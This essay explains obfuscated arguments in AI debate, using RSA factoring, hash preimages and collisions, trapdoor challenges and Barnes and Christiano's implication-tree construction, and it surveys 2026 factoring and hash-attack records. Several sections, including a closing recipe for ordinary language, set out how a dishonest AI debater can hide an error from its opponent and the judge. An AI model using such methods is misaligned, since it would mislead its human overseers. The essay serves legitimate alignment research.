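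A judge who doesn't check everything can still learn from an opponent's failure to find a mistake. Suppose the judge starts at even odds on whether the honest argument contains an error, and believes that the opponent would find an existing error 99 times in 100. If the opponent names no error, the probability of an error falls from 50% to about 1%. If the opponent names no error in the dishonest argument, the probability stays at about 50%, because an opponent would almost never find the false leaf. To use this difference, the honest debater has to convince the judge that checking a primality proof is much easier than factoring. Barnes and Christiano thought this might well be possible here.

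Barnes and Christiano also thought that people could learn to recognise and forbid arguments of this kind. The dishonest argument openly depends on an enormous search that nobody has carried out. A judge with no knowledge of number theory can still ask how the debater knows that none of 10^307 numbers divides RSA-2048, and can test the reply, for instance by having the opponent ask the same question about a number newly made by multiplying two others. Barnes and Christiano offered the example as a simplified illustration. They were worried instead about arguments where the honest side is also long and intricate. They pointed out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, although those proofs were far shorter than a list of possible factors.

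### How hard factoring is in late 2026

The best factoring methods don't check the leaves, so the size of the tree does not keep the false leaf hidden. The number field sieve, the fastest known method for large numbers of this kind, looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder on division by N. For 8051, such a pair is 90 and 7, since 90² = 8100 = 8051 + 49 and 7² = 49. So 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97, which gives the factors without any trial division. For a large N, the method collects a vast number of partial matches and combines them into a pair of squares.

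This method produced several records in 2026. On 3 September Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced a factor of RSA-260. The previous record, RSA-250, dated from 2020, and Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set it, told Scientific American (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*) that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation. Sixteen days after Lu's announcement, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with the help of the company's model Claude, and published both factors in *RSA-896* (2026). In November Lu added RSA-270, which is one binary digit shorter than RSA-896. As Cook explains in *New RSA number factored*, some RSA numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in binary digits.

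The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* listed the following figures on 1 December 2026. A GPU-year is the work one graphics processor, a chip that performs many calculations in parallel, does in a year.

| Number | Binary digits | Status | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | factored February 2020 | about 2,700 processor-core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | factored September 2026 | about 13.5 GPU-years |
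| RSA-896 | 896 | factored September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |
| RSA-1024 | 1,024 | not factored | about 30 times RSA-896 |
| RSA-2048 | 2,048 | not factored | about 3.5 × 10^10 times RSA-896 |

The last two rows are extrapolations from the standard formula for the running time of the number field sieve, exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)). The formula ignores memory and communication between machines, so the ratios are accurate only to an order of magnitude. Factoring RSA-2048 would take about 10^12 GPU-years by these ratios.

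The September records came from better engineering. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, and that the run then took ten days. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) also attributes the result to coordinated computing capacity rather than a new algorithm. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, still places RSA-2048 beyond the reach of non-quantum computers.

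In November Google DeepMind reported two results on RSA keys with 1,024 binary digits, a length still used in older systems. Kovacs's *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026) says that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the computation needed to forge a signature and found a way to factor such keys with less computation. Keys of 2,048 binary digits or more remain secure. A Russian report, Antipov's *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки* ("Four billion queries for one forgery", 2026), says the computation fell by a factor of 3.5. Only the factoring result bears on the dishonest debater's argument, because a forger can imitate a signature without learning p. Even if the whole reduction applied to factoring, making the key about 50 binary digits longer would cancel it.

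Later that month a rumour spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a way to factor in polynomial time. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) traces it to a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and to six mathematics papers that Google released on the same day. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation that either company had such an algorithm. On 30 November, Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) described Anthropic's forthcoming result as a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, on which newer encryption schemes depend, and the result does not concern factoring. Aaronson had heard many other rumours about dangers to current encryption, but had no specific information about any.

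The improved bound that Faisal reported comes from Google's factoring paper. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, read the paper as a proof that the number field sieve is as fast as cryptographers had long assumed, which leaves the recommended key lengths unchanged. Faisal called the algorithm deterministic, but Cook (2026), apparently writing about the same work in *Las Vegas, Monte Carlo, and Integer Factorization*, classes it as a Las Vegas algorithm, which makes random choices and varies in running time but never gives a wrong answer. Whichever description is right, the algorithm does not help the honest debater find p any sooner.

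Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor in polynomial time, but existing machines are far too small to factor RSA-2048. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* gives 21 as the largest number factored on quantum hardware with Shor's algorithm, while Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, recognises nothing above 15. The site also cites a 2025 estimate by Craig Gidney that a machine with fewer than a million error-prone qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, would be enough to factor RSA-2048.

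### What a larger number restores

A dishonest debater who argued today that RSA-896 has no factors would lose at once. The tree has about 6 × 10^134 leaves, but the honest debater can quote Weis's smaller factor and the judge can check it by division. RSA-1024 is no longer safe against a rich opponent either, because factoring it would take about 900 GPU-years, or five months on 2,048 graphics processors. The dishonest debater could still use RSA-2048.

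Whether factoring a number is feasible also depends on how much computation the debaters may use. Training by debate involves many debates, and no developer would use 30 GPU-years on each. An honest debater with an ordinary amount of computation would therefore still be unable to factor an unfamiliar number the size of RSA-896.

When factoring gets easier, the dishonest debater can choose a longer number. By the same formula, adding about 440 binary digits to a number the size of RSA-2048 offsets a thousandfold gain in computing power. If trial division up to √N were the best method, about 20 would be enough, but 440 are still easy to add. Going from 2,048 binary digits to 4,096 makes factoring about 800 billion times harder. The honest debater's primality test takes only about eight times as long, because it needs twice as many squarings and each takes four times the work by ordinary long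 multiplication.

If there were a practical polynomial-time factoring algorithm, the dishonest debater could no longer escape this way and would need a different kind of hard problem. If factoring time grew with the cube of the number of digits, as it roughly does for Shor's algorithm with ordinary multiplication, doubling the digits would make the search eight times longer too, and the honest debater could keep up at any length.

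## Arguments about hash functions: no preimage, no collision

Any one-way function can replace factoring in such an argument. A preimage of an output is an input that produces it. The dishonest debater claims that some output has no preimage, then splits the possible inputs into smaller and smaller groups. The judge can test any single input with one calculation, but there are far too many inputs to test them all. How the honest debater knows that the claim is false, and how certain they can be, depends on the function.

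### A function that reaches every output exactly once

A permutation is a function that maps a set to itself so that each output comes from exactly one input. Let f be a one-way permutation of the strings of n bits. The dishonest debater picks an output y and claims that no input gives y. The first bit splits this into two claims, that no input starting with 0 gives y and that no input starting with 1 does. The next split uses the second bit, and so on for n levels. Exactly one claim at each level is false, including one of the 2^n leaves, because only one input gives y.

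The powers of 3 modulo 17 give a small example. For x = 0, 1, 2, ..., 15, dividing 3^x by 17 leaves the remainders 1, 3, 9, 10, 13, 5, 15, 11, 16, 14, 8, 7, 4, 12, 2 and 6, so every number from 1 to 16 appears once. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that no x gives 7. This is false because x = 11, which is 1011 in binary, gives 7. The false claims are then the original one, the ones about inputs starting with 1, 10 and 101, and the one at the leaf 1011.

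The honest debater can show that some x gives 7 without using the list. By Fermat's little theorem, 3^16 leaves remainder 1, and the smallest positive exponent that does so must divide 16. If that exponent were less than 16, it would divide 8, and 3^8 would also leave remainder 1. But 3^8 leaves remainder 16, so the smallest exponent is 16. If two of the 16 powers left the same remainder, the difference between their exponents would be a smaller exponent that leaves remainder 1. The 16 remainders are therefore all different, and since only 16 are possible, 7 must be among them. The same check works for a large prime p if the debater knows the prime factors of p − 1. Finding x is then the discrete logarithm problem, which no published method for ordinary computers can feasibly solve for well-chosen 2,048-bit primes.

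The dishonest debater must choose the splits carefully. The last bit of x is easy to find, because 7^8 would leave remainder 1 if x were even, but it leaves 16. Splitting first into even and odd inputs would therefore show the opponent which claim to attack. Splitting on the first bit is safer, because Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali proved in 1984 that anyone who can tell noticeably better than chance whether x lies in the lower or upper half of its range can compute x. Correct answers at all n levels would reveal x bit by bit, much as the interval questions would lead to a factor of RSA-2048.

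The main candidates for one-way permutations come from number theory, and Shor's quantum algorithm can factor integers and compute discrete logarithms. Hash functions don't depend on number theory, but if they are used instead, the honest debater no longer has a proof that a preimage exists.

### An output that almost certainly has a preimage

Let h be a hash function with an n-bit output. The dishonest debater claims that no input of n + 10 bits gives the all-zero output. An input that does, called a witness, would refute the claim. Searching for such inputs is known as proof of work, since finding one shows that somebody has done a lot of computing. Bitcoin uses SHA-256 (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256*), a US federal standard with a 256-bit output. Its miners solve an easier version of the problem, in which the output only has to start with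 a certain number of zeros.

Cryptographers usually reason about h as if someone had chosen each output by tossing n coins. Each input then gives all zeros with probability 2^−n, and there are 2^(n+10) inputs. The probability that none of them does is

(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(n+10)) ≈ e^−1024,

or about 2 in 10^445. The ten extra bits are essential. With witnesses of only n bits the probability would be e^−1, or 37%, and the honest debater wouldn't know which side was right. Each further bit squares this probability.

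The expected number of false leaves is 1,024, and the actual number is almost certainly between 850 and 1,200. With so many, both halves of the tree contain plenty of false leaves, so the honest debater's first few choices are easy.

| Splits so far | Expected false leaves below a claim | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 4 | 98% |
| 10 | 1 | 63% |
| 12 | 1/4 | 22% |
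| 20 | 1/1,024 | 0.1% |

For SHA-256, the tree is 266 levels deep, so a debater who chooses blindly will almost certainly be attacking a true claim long before reaching a leaf. Finding a witness by trial and error takes about 2^256 evaluations.

The figure e^−1024 overstates how sure anyone can be. SHA-256 is a fixed function, not one drawn at random, and nobody has proved that it ever outputs all zeros. Let g be a function that equals h except that wherever h outputs all zeros, g outputs a 1 in the last place. No feasible number of trials would distinguish g from h, yet the dishonest debater's claim is true of g. The honest debater therefore has to argue from the design of SHA-256, which includes no such exception and has no known property with the same effect. The chance of an unnoticed property is surely small, but nobody can calculate it, and it must be far larger than e^−1024.

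Experiments partly support the coin-tossing picture. It predicts that an output with k leading zeros should turn up about once in 2^k tries, and Bitcoin's miners, who apply SHA-256 twice, had reached almost 80 leading zeros by 2025. But an input that gives 80 zeros is no closer to one that gives 256. Beyond about 80 zeros the picture is an extrapolation, which a dishonest debater can fairly call unproved. In this respect the example suits a dishonest debater better than the RSA-2048 example, where the judge could check the whole honest proof.

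### More inputs than outputs

Two different inputs that give the same output form a collision. The dishonest debater now claims that no two inputs of n + 1 bits collide under h. There are 2^(n+1) inputs and only 2^n outputs, so by the pigeonhole principle at least two inputs must share an output, and the claim is false. This proof requires no assumption about randomness, so it applies to SHA-256, the altered function g, and any function that the dishonest debater might design.

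The leaves are now pairs of inputs. With 3-bit inputs and 2-bit outputs there are 28 pairs, and at least 4 of them collide, because collisions are fewest when each of the four outputs comes from two inputs. In general, with (n+1)-bit inputs and n-bit outputs, the fraction of pairs that collide is at least 1/(2^(n+1) − 1).

Suppose the dishonest debater divides the inputs into two halves and claims that there is no collision within the lower half, none within the upper half, and none between the halves. Each half has 2^n inputs, which could all have different outputs. For example, if h gives the remainder on division by 4 and the inputs are 0 to 7, the collisions are 0 with 4, 1 with 5, 2 with 6 and 3 with 7, all between the halves. After just this one split, the honest debater knows that one of the three claims is false but can't tell which by counting alone.

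If h behaves like a random function, all three claims are false, and the honest debater can keep attacking the lower half for many levels. A group of k inputs contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so even a fairly small group contains collisions. For SHA-256, the debater can continue for 125 levels, down to a group of 2^132 inputs in which about 128 pairs should collide. The debater could also ignore the tree and look for any collision, since one is enough to refute the original claim. By the same count of pairs, this takes about 2^128 evaluations, which is infeasible but far fewer than finding a preimage takes.

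| Claim, for 256-bit outputs | Leaves | False leaves | Basis for knowing it is false | Evaluations to find a false leaf by generic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No input gives y, for a permutation | 2^256 | exactly 1 | a proof that f is a permutation | about 2^255 |
| No 266-bit input gives all zeros | 2^266 | about 1,024 | h seems to behave randomly | about 2^256 |
| No two 257-bit inputs collide | about 2^513 | at least 2^256 | counting | about 2^128 |

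The last column applies to a searcher who treats the function as a black box. Number-theoretic permutations can be attacked much faster, which is why they need inputs of thousands of bits.

Collisions of SHA-256 exist, so a two-line program that prints one exists too. For a single fixed function like this, the assumption that collisions are "infeasible" to find therefore means that nobody knows such a program or any feasible way to find one.

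### Flaws that the arguer planted

A dishonest debater can choose y for the permutation argument in two ways. The debater can pick y at random, so that nobody knows the input that gives it, or pick x at random and announce y = f(x), which plants a flaw at a leaf the debater knows. Because f is a permutation, both methods make every y equally likely, so nobody can tell from y which one the debater used, even with unlimited computing power.

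Only the unplanted version meets Barnes and Christiano's definition. The honest debater's task is equally hard in both versions, but a rule that let the opponent read a debater's working would expose only a planted flaw, because the debater who planted it has x somewhere in that working. Training copies of one network against each other doesn't remove the planter's advantage, since the copies have the same abilities but need not share a number that one of them picked in private.

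Planting a witness for the all-zero output of SHA-256 means finding an input that hashes to it, which is the original problem. Only the designers had an opportunity to plant one, because they chose the function's constants. They limited that opportunity by taking the constants from the square and cube roots of the first primes, so anyone can see where they came from.

A debater who may propose the hash function can build in a collision that is hard for an opponent to find. For example, the debater could choose a large prime p, a base g and a second number k, and define the hash of a pair (a, b) as the remainder when g^a × k^b is divided by p. If the debater chose a secret s and set k to g^s mod p, the inputs (s, 0) and (0, 1) collide, because both give k. An opponent who sees only p, g and k would have to solve a discrete logarithm problem to find s.

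### The trapdoor challenge

Planting can also help the honest side. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that an honest debater who can't find the flaw might still show that the opponent had no way of knowing its subclaims to be true. The honest debater makes up a similar problem together with its solution, which is called a trapdoor instance, and puts it to a fresh copy of the opponent that has not seen the debate. The procedure has four steps:

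1. The dishonest debater writes out an argument, including an answer to each subproblem.
2. The honest debater either attacks one of these answers or gives a trapdoor instance to the fresh copy.
3. If the copy commits itself to an answer, the honest debater may continue the debate on the trapdoor instance, where it knows the solution.
4. If the copy replies that it doesn't know, the honest debater has to attack something in the original argument after all.

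This works only if the honest debater can make trapdoor instances and the copy cannot tell them from the problems that really come up in the debate.

Factoring meets both conditions. The honest debater picks two new primes, say 89 and 101, and asks about their product, 8989. If the copy claims that no number from 2 to 94 divides 8989, the honest debater challenges the range containing 89 at each split, until the judge divides 8989 by 89. Primes of 1,024 bits work the same way. They must come from the same distribution as those in the real problem, or the copy could recognise the test and claim not to know the answer only on the test. One-way permutations are better still, because f(x) for a random x has exactly the same distribution as a random y.

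Brown-Cohen and Irving give proof of work as a counterexample. Their hash function h takes 2n bits and returns n. The problem is to find, for a random n-bit x, an n-bit w that makes h(x, w) all zeros. To make a trapdoor instance, the honest debater needs a random-looking x and a w that works for it. If it chooses x first, it has to solve the original problem, and choosing w first is no easier. Finding even one suitable pair takes about 2^n evaluations, so the honest debater can't set a test to which it knows the answer. The challenge fails against the claim about collisions in SHA-256 for the same reason.

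Changing the target from all zeros to a random y makes the challenge possible again. The problem is then to find a w for which h(x, w) = y. The honest debater picks x and w at random and computes y from them. This y depends on x, whereas in the original problem the two are independent, but no feasible method can detect the difference without w.

Brown-Cohen and Irving tentatively attribute this to the freedom to choose the output. They see the same freedom in other problems that people know how to build around a hidden solution. In k-SAT, each constraint requires at least one of k yes-or-no unknowns to have the value the constraint states for it. The maker picks values for all the unknowns first, then writes constraints that those values satisfy. The planted clique problem is to find a large group of nodes in a network that are all linked to one another. The maker picks a group and adds the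 missing links.

Many search problems have the form "given x and y, find a w for which the program M outputs y on inputs x and w". The maker can always choose x and w and run M to get y, but it is hard to choose them so that x and y look like those in a real debate. A hash function removes this difficulty by scrambling its inputs. Other programs may not. For example, if M checks whether a delivery schedule w meets every deadline in x, almost any random schedule fails. The maker therefore nearly always gets the output "fail", while the debate is about schedules that pass.

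One way around this would be to turn the failures into questions of their own. If w fails the check M, the maker asks for an input that passes the opposite check, and w is a solution to that. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that this would work if every question came up in debates about as often as its opposite, within a factor that is polynomial in the size of the problem. They reject the condition as unreasonable because of the following pair:

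- Shortest path: given a network, two points and a number k, is there a route of length at most k between the points that visits no point twice?
- Longest path: is there such a route of length more than k?

Any navigation program can answer the first question quickly. The second is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. For example, if the network has n points and k = n − 2, the question is whether a route can visit every point exactly once. Debaters who can easily find short routes would therefore also have to answer questions about long ones, and their failure would be no evidence about their honesty on the first question.

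A commenter on the post raised a more basic objection, that the copy can answer "I don't know". Even a fresh copy would notice that it lacked the secret factors, so it could behave differently from a debater who had planted them. The reply was that repeated answers of "I don't know" count as evidence only if there is an argument that the test problems are about as hard as the original. Brown-Cohen and Irving did not know how to define that similarity usefully, so they could not make the protocol work, though they were preparing a different one.

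Some numbers are much easier to factor than others of the same length. If the two prime factors of N are very close together, writing N as a difference of two squares quickly reveals them, as it did for 8051. An opponent who says it can't factor a thousand random products can still claim that the disputed number has some special weakness. To rule that out, the honest debater would have to know a lot about a number it can't factor.

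### The security of hash functions in use

SHA-256 scrambles each block of input in 64 steps, and researchers measure progress by how many of these steps an attack covers. Alamgir, Nejati and Bright (2024), in *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT*, attribute trust in SHA-256 to more than twenty years of intense scrutiny. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the record for preimages from 45 steps to 47 in *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks*. They describe their results as the first improvement in theoretical attacks on this family of hash functions in a decade. Such attacks may save very little work. For 41 steps, an abstract that Hettinga (2013) circulated as *Preimage Attacks on 41-Step SHA-256 and 46-Step SHA-512* gives the work as 2^253.5, about a sixth of the work of trying inputs at random.

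Collision attacks cover fewer steps, but researchers have carried some out. Until this year the longest version of SHA-256 with a practical attack had 31 steps. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised this to 35. A follow-up, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), refers in its title to the related function SHA-512; its method fails for 39 steps of SHA-256. For SHA-256, it reduced the work for 36 steps to 2^58.1, which is within practical reach, and gave the first attack on 38 steps, which takes 2^104.3 work. Nobody can run an attack that large, so that figure depends on the analysis being right.

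MD5, which has a 128-bit output, is much weaker against collision attacks than preimage attacks. Researchers published the first collisions in 2004, and a laptop can now find new ones in seconds, so an honest debater can refute "no two inputs collide" by showing a pair. Finding a preimage is still infeasible. Even after improvements by Guo and colleagues, the known attack on the full function takes only slightly less computation than trying inputs at random. According to *Meet-in-the-Middle Preimage Attacks Revisited* (2013), it also produces only messages of more than 2^32 blocks, or about 275 gigabytes. A dishonest debater could therefore still claim, without being refuted, that no input gives MD5's all-zero output. In 2017, a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published a collision for SHA-1, the predecessor of SHA-256's family.

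Collision resistance doesn't guarantee preimage resistance either. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026) gives the example of VSH, a hash function built from RSA-like operations. It had a proof that collisions are hard to find, but it turned out not to resist preimage attacks.

Aumasson uses VSH to show that mathematical structure makes proofs possible but also gives attackers something to exploit. Designers give most hash functions as little structure as they can. BLAKE3 is a long sequence of additions, rotations and bitwise comparisons. Nearly all attacks on such functions work by tracking how a small change in the input spreads through the steps, an approach people have explored for decades. Aumasson therefore expects that AI models will not break the established designs, though they may find mistakes in published estimates of the resources that attacks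 require.

Aumasson made this prediction in July 2026, before the wave of AI-generated mathematics that autumn, so it deserves less confidence now than it did then. The AI results that prompted the article were about kinds of cryptography other than hash functions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports attacks on the signature scheme HAWK and on a shortened version of the cipher AES.

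In early December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. Officials saw no immediate threat, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, attributes the warning to unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic, and adds that, as far as outsiders can tell, encryption has not been "cracked". *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes the planned replacements, which are for digital signatures and for methods of agreeing on a secret key.

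Quantum computers threaten hash functions much less than they threaten factoring. Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm would reduce the work of finding a SHA-256 preimage from about 2^256 evaluations to about 2^128, which is still infeasible. A dishonest debater could restore the 2^256 margin by switching to SHA-512, whose outputs are twice as long.

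## Chains of logical steps that are each almost certainly true

A tree of factors or preimages can support false claims only about factors or preimages. An appendix to Barnes and Christiano's post describes a construction that works for any false claim. It needs only "if ... then" and many statements that are each about as likely to be true as false.

Logicians write "if A, then F" as A ⇒ F. This implication is false only when A is true and F is false. If A is false, the implication is true whatever F is, so "if 7 is even, then 91 is prime" counts as true.

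### Splitting a claim that may be true

The dishonest debater defends a false statement F by picking a statement A that both sides consider 50% likely and claiming both A and A ⇒ F, which together imply F. Exactly one of the two claims is false. It is A ⇒ F if A is true, and A otherwise.

The next split is harder to design, because the claim that comes under attack may well be true. Suppose it is A. If the debater defended A with some unrelated statement B and the implication B ⇒ A, the argument would gain an error whenever A was true and B false, and each extra error gives the honest debater another chance. Barnes and Christiano avoid this by splitting a claim P, with the help of a 50% statement Q, into

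- Q ⇒ P
- (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P

If both parts are true, so is P. There are four cases:

| P | Q | Q ⇒ P | (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | true |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false |

If a claim is true, both of its parts are true, whatever Q is. If the claim is false, exactly one part is false, which is the first part when Q is true and the second when Q is false.

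The nested implication is false only when P and Q are both false, so it is equivalent to "if Q is false, then P". Together, the two parts form a proof by cases: P holds if Q is true, and P also holds if Q is false. Mathematicians often argue this way, but they give a reason for P in each case. The dishonest debater has no such reasons and relies on the rule that an implication is true whenever its premise is false.

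Rewriting the claims as cases also keeps them short. The nested form contains P twice, so a claim can double in length at each level, and after 20 levels the longest leaf would have about 1.6 million letters. A leaf written as a case needs at most 21 letters.

### Two levels in full

Let F be the false statement "91 is prime" (91 = 7 × 13). The other statements can be about anything, such as the decimal digits of π. Let A be "the 100th digit is even", B "the 98th digit is even" and C "the 99th digit is even". The debater claims A and A ⇒ F, then splits A using B and splits A ⇒ F using C.

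| Leaf | Formula | In words | False when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | B ⇒ A | if the 98th digit is even, so is the 100th | A is false, B is true |
| 1.2 | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | if the 98th digit is odd, the 100th is even | A is false, B is false |
| 2.1 | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | if the 99th and 100th digits are both even, 91 is prime | A is true, C is true |
| 2.2 | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | if the 99th digit is odd and the 100th even, 91 is prime | A is true, C is false |

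The 98th, 99th and 100th digits are 6, 7 and 9. So leaf 1.1 is false, and the other three are true because their conditions fail. Someone who hasn't looked up the digits would consider the four combinations in the last column equally likely, and so would give each leaf a 75% chance of being true.

Barnes and Christiano's proof covers the two possibilities for A. If A is true, then 1.1 and 1.2 are true, and so is one of 2.1 and 2.2, depending on C. If A is false, then A ⇒ F is true, so 2.1 and 2.2 are true, and so is one of 1.1 and 1.2, depending on B. Either way at least three leaves are true, and the fourth must be false because all four together would imply F.

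### Any number of levels

The same reasoning works at any depth. Suppose exactly one claim at some level is false. The debater splits each true claim into two true ones, and the false claim into one true and one false. So the next level also has exactly one false claim. After d levels, exactly one of the 2^d leaves is false.

If each new statement is 50% likely given the statements above it, every leaf is equally likely to be the false one, so each leaf in a tree with d levels is true with probability 1 − 2^−d. With 20 levels, each of the 1,048,576 leaves is 99.9999% likely to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the same effect for splits into q parts, where the doubt about any one part is 1/q after the first split and at most 1/q² after the second.

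A judge who treats the leaves as independent will multiply the probabilities of all 1,048,576 leaves and conclude that the argument has about a 37% chance of being sound, although the honest debater knows that the chance is zero. The correct calculation multiplies the probability of each leaf given that the earlier leaves are true. For the four leaves about π, these probabilities are 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0, so their product is 0.

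Barnes and Christiano had already added a rule of this kind to their debates. When answering about a debater's claim, both sides assume that the same debater's earlier claims are true. The honest debater can then say that A is 50% likely and that A ⇒ F is certainly false if A is true. But in a long list of leaves, the chance that a leaf is false, given that all earlier ones are true, stays tiny until almost the end. Even after a million true leaves out of 1,048,576, the chance that the next one is false is only 1 in 48,576.

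### What the honest debater has to know

The honest debater needs only the truth values of the d statements along one path to find the false leaf. In the example, the 100th digit is odd, so the false claim is A, not A ⇒ F. The 98th digit is even, so the false part of A is leaf 1.1. The 99th digit doesn't matter. If every split uses a new statement, a 20-level tree contains 1,048,575 statements, but the honest debater has to settle only 20 of them.

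This is a known fact about resolution, a proof method whose only rule derives P from "P or Q" and "P or not Q". That rule is the dishonest debater's split in reverse. *Proofs, Circuits, and Communication* (2022) describes the connection for tree-shaped proofs, which start from statements that cannot all be true and end in a contradiction. Such a proof with d levels exists exactly when someone can always find a false starting statement by asking for at most d truth values, choosing each question based on the earlier answers.

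The debater can also use the same d statements throughout, one for each level. Each leaf then rules out one combination of truth values, and together the leaves rule out every combination. *Unsatisfiable Linear CNF Formulas Are Large and Complex* (2009) notes that such a set is minimal, meaning that if any one of its 2^d members is removed, the rest could all be true. So the dishonest debater can't shorten the argument by dropping leaves, and checking all the leaves but one would not establish F.

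The logical form alone therefore does not hide the error. Anyone with a list of the digits of π can refute the argument that 91 is prime, because each truth value rules out half of the remaining leaves. This shortcut is unavailable when the leaves are black boxes, as in the limit that Li and colleagues proved. The error is hidden only if the honest debater cannot determine whether the statements are true and has to guess. Guessing at each of 20 levels leads to the false leaf about once in a million attempts.

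### Statements that nobody can settle

The dishonest debater needs statements that neither debater can settle, but the judge must still be able to check a leaf. If each statement were a claim that some medieval king had an even number of hairs on his head, the honest debater could never find the false leaf, but the judge could not confirm a true one either.

The bits of an unknown preimage meet both requirements, though this is an inference from the construction and not something Barnes and Christiano propose. Let f be a one-way permutation and y an output whose input x nobody knows. The dishonest debater splits F into cases by the bits of x, one at each level, so each leaf has the form "if the input that gives y is w, then F" for some string w. The judge computes f(w). The leaf is true unless f(w) is y, in which case it amounts to F with nothing left to support it, and the dishonest debater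 has lost.

With the powers of 3 modulo 17 and y = 7, there are 16 leaves, one for each w from 0 to 15. Each is the statement that if 3^w leaves remainder 7 when divided by 17, then 91 is prime. Only the leaf for w = 11 is false, because 3^11 leaves remainder 7 and 91 is 7 × 13. Finding the false leaf therefore means finding the preimage of 7.

Some of the bits can be easy to compute. An easy bit lets the honest debater choose correctly at one level, which only halves the search. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin also showed in 1989 how to get an unpredictable statement from any one-way function. The statement is that x has an odd number of 1s in a randomly chosen set of positions. Nobody who knows only f(x) and the positions can feasibly predict whether it is true noticeably better than by guessing.

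A dishonest debater can thus defend any false conclusion with an argument whose error is infeasible to find. But the honest debater can easily show that such an argument is no evidence for its conclusion. If "91 is composite" replaces "91 is prime", every leaf the judge is likely to check remains true for the same reason as before, so the argument works equally well for both answers. An argument can mislead a careful judge only if its statements are relevant to the question.

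### The recipe for ordinary language

Barnes and Christiano also give an informal recipe, which they used in debates about physics problems. The debater starts with an answer that may or may not be true, and then:

1. picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong;
2. makes sure that the subclaim is substantial enough to support the answer if everyone assumes it, even if it is in fact false;
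3. makes sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say;
4. argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.

The debater then repeats these steps for whichever of the two claims comes under attack.

The first step is modelled on the logical construction. In a footnote, Barnes and Christiano suggest that the subclaim in formal logic could be "if my answer is wrong, then Q is false". With P as the answer, this is equivalent to Q ⇒ P, which is certainly true if P is right and 50% likely to be true if P is wrong.

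In ordinary language, the debater looks for a less artificial subclaim. Suppose the dispute is about where a warehouse fire began, and the dishonest debater blames an electrical panel. One suitable subclaim is that the panel was overheating before the alarm went off. This is very likely if the fire began there, and in an old building perhaps 50% likely even if it began elsewhere. The debater now claims that the panel was overheating, and that if it was, the fire began there. If the first claim is challenged, the debater might support it by claiming that the lights had flickered that evening.

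At each step the honest debater may attack the wrong claim. If the panel was overheating, attacking the first claim leaves the dishonest debater defending the truth. If it wasn't overheating, attacking the second claim lets the dishonest debater argue from a false premise, because the rules allow both sides to assume the first claim while discussing the second. Barnes and Christiano expect that after many rounds the dishonest debater will either be defending a true claim or have collected enough false assumptions to defend a false one easily.

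If a subclaim is certain when the answer is right and 50% likely when it is wrong, assuming the subclaim is true doubles the odds in favour of the answer. Assuming ten independent subclaims of this kind multiplies the odds by 1,024. A judge who initially gave the panel theory one chance in a thousand would, after assuming all ten, consider it about as likely as not.

Even a dishonest debater who knows where the error is can exploit the same pair of claims by leaving the subclaim vague, a trick Barnes described to Filan (2021). The debater gives the subclaim a weak, easily defended meaning if the opponent attacks it, but a strong meaning from which the answer follows if the opponent attacks the implication. Barnes and Christiano countered this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know which claim is under attack and so has to commit to one meaning. Questioning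 a copy doesn't help against the recipe, because a debater can define every term precisely and still not know which claim is false.

### Where the recipe may fail

Implications in ordinary language differ from logical ones. In logic, "if the panel was overheating, the fire began there" is automatically true if the panel was cool. A judge would read the sentence as a claim about evidence and find it weak whether the panel was hot or cool, since panels often overheat without starting a fire. So both of the dishonest debater's claims can be bad, and the honest debater can safely attack the implication.

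This defence weakens as the debate goes on. Each time the honest debater attacks the implication, the dishonest debater adds another subclaim for the judge to assume. Once there are ten, the inference from them to the answer may be reasonable. The error is then in one or more of the subclaims, which the honest debater chose not to attack.

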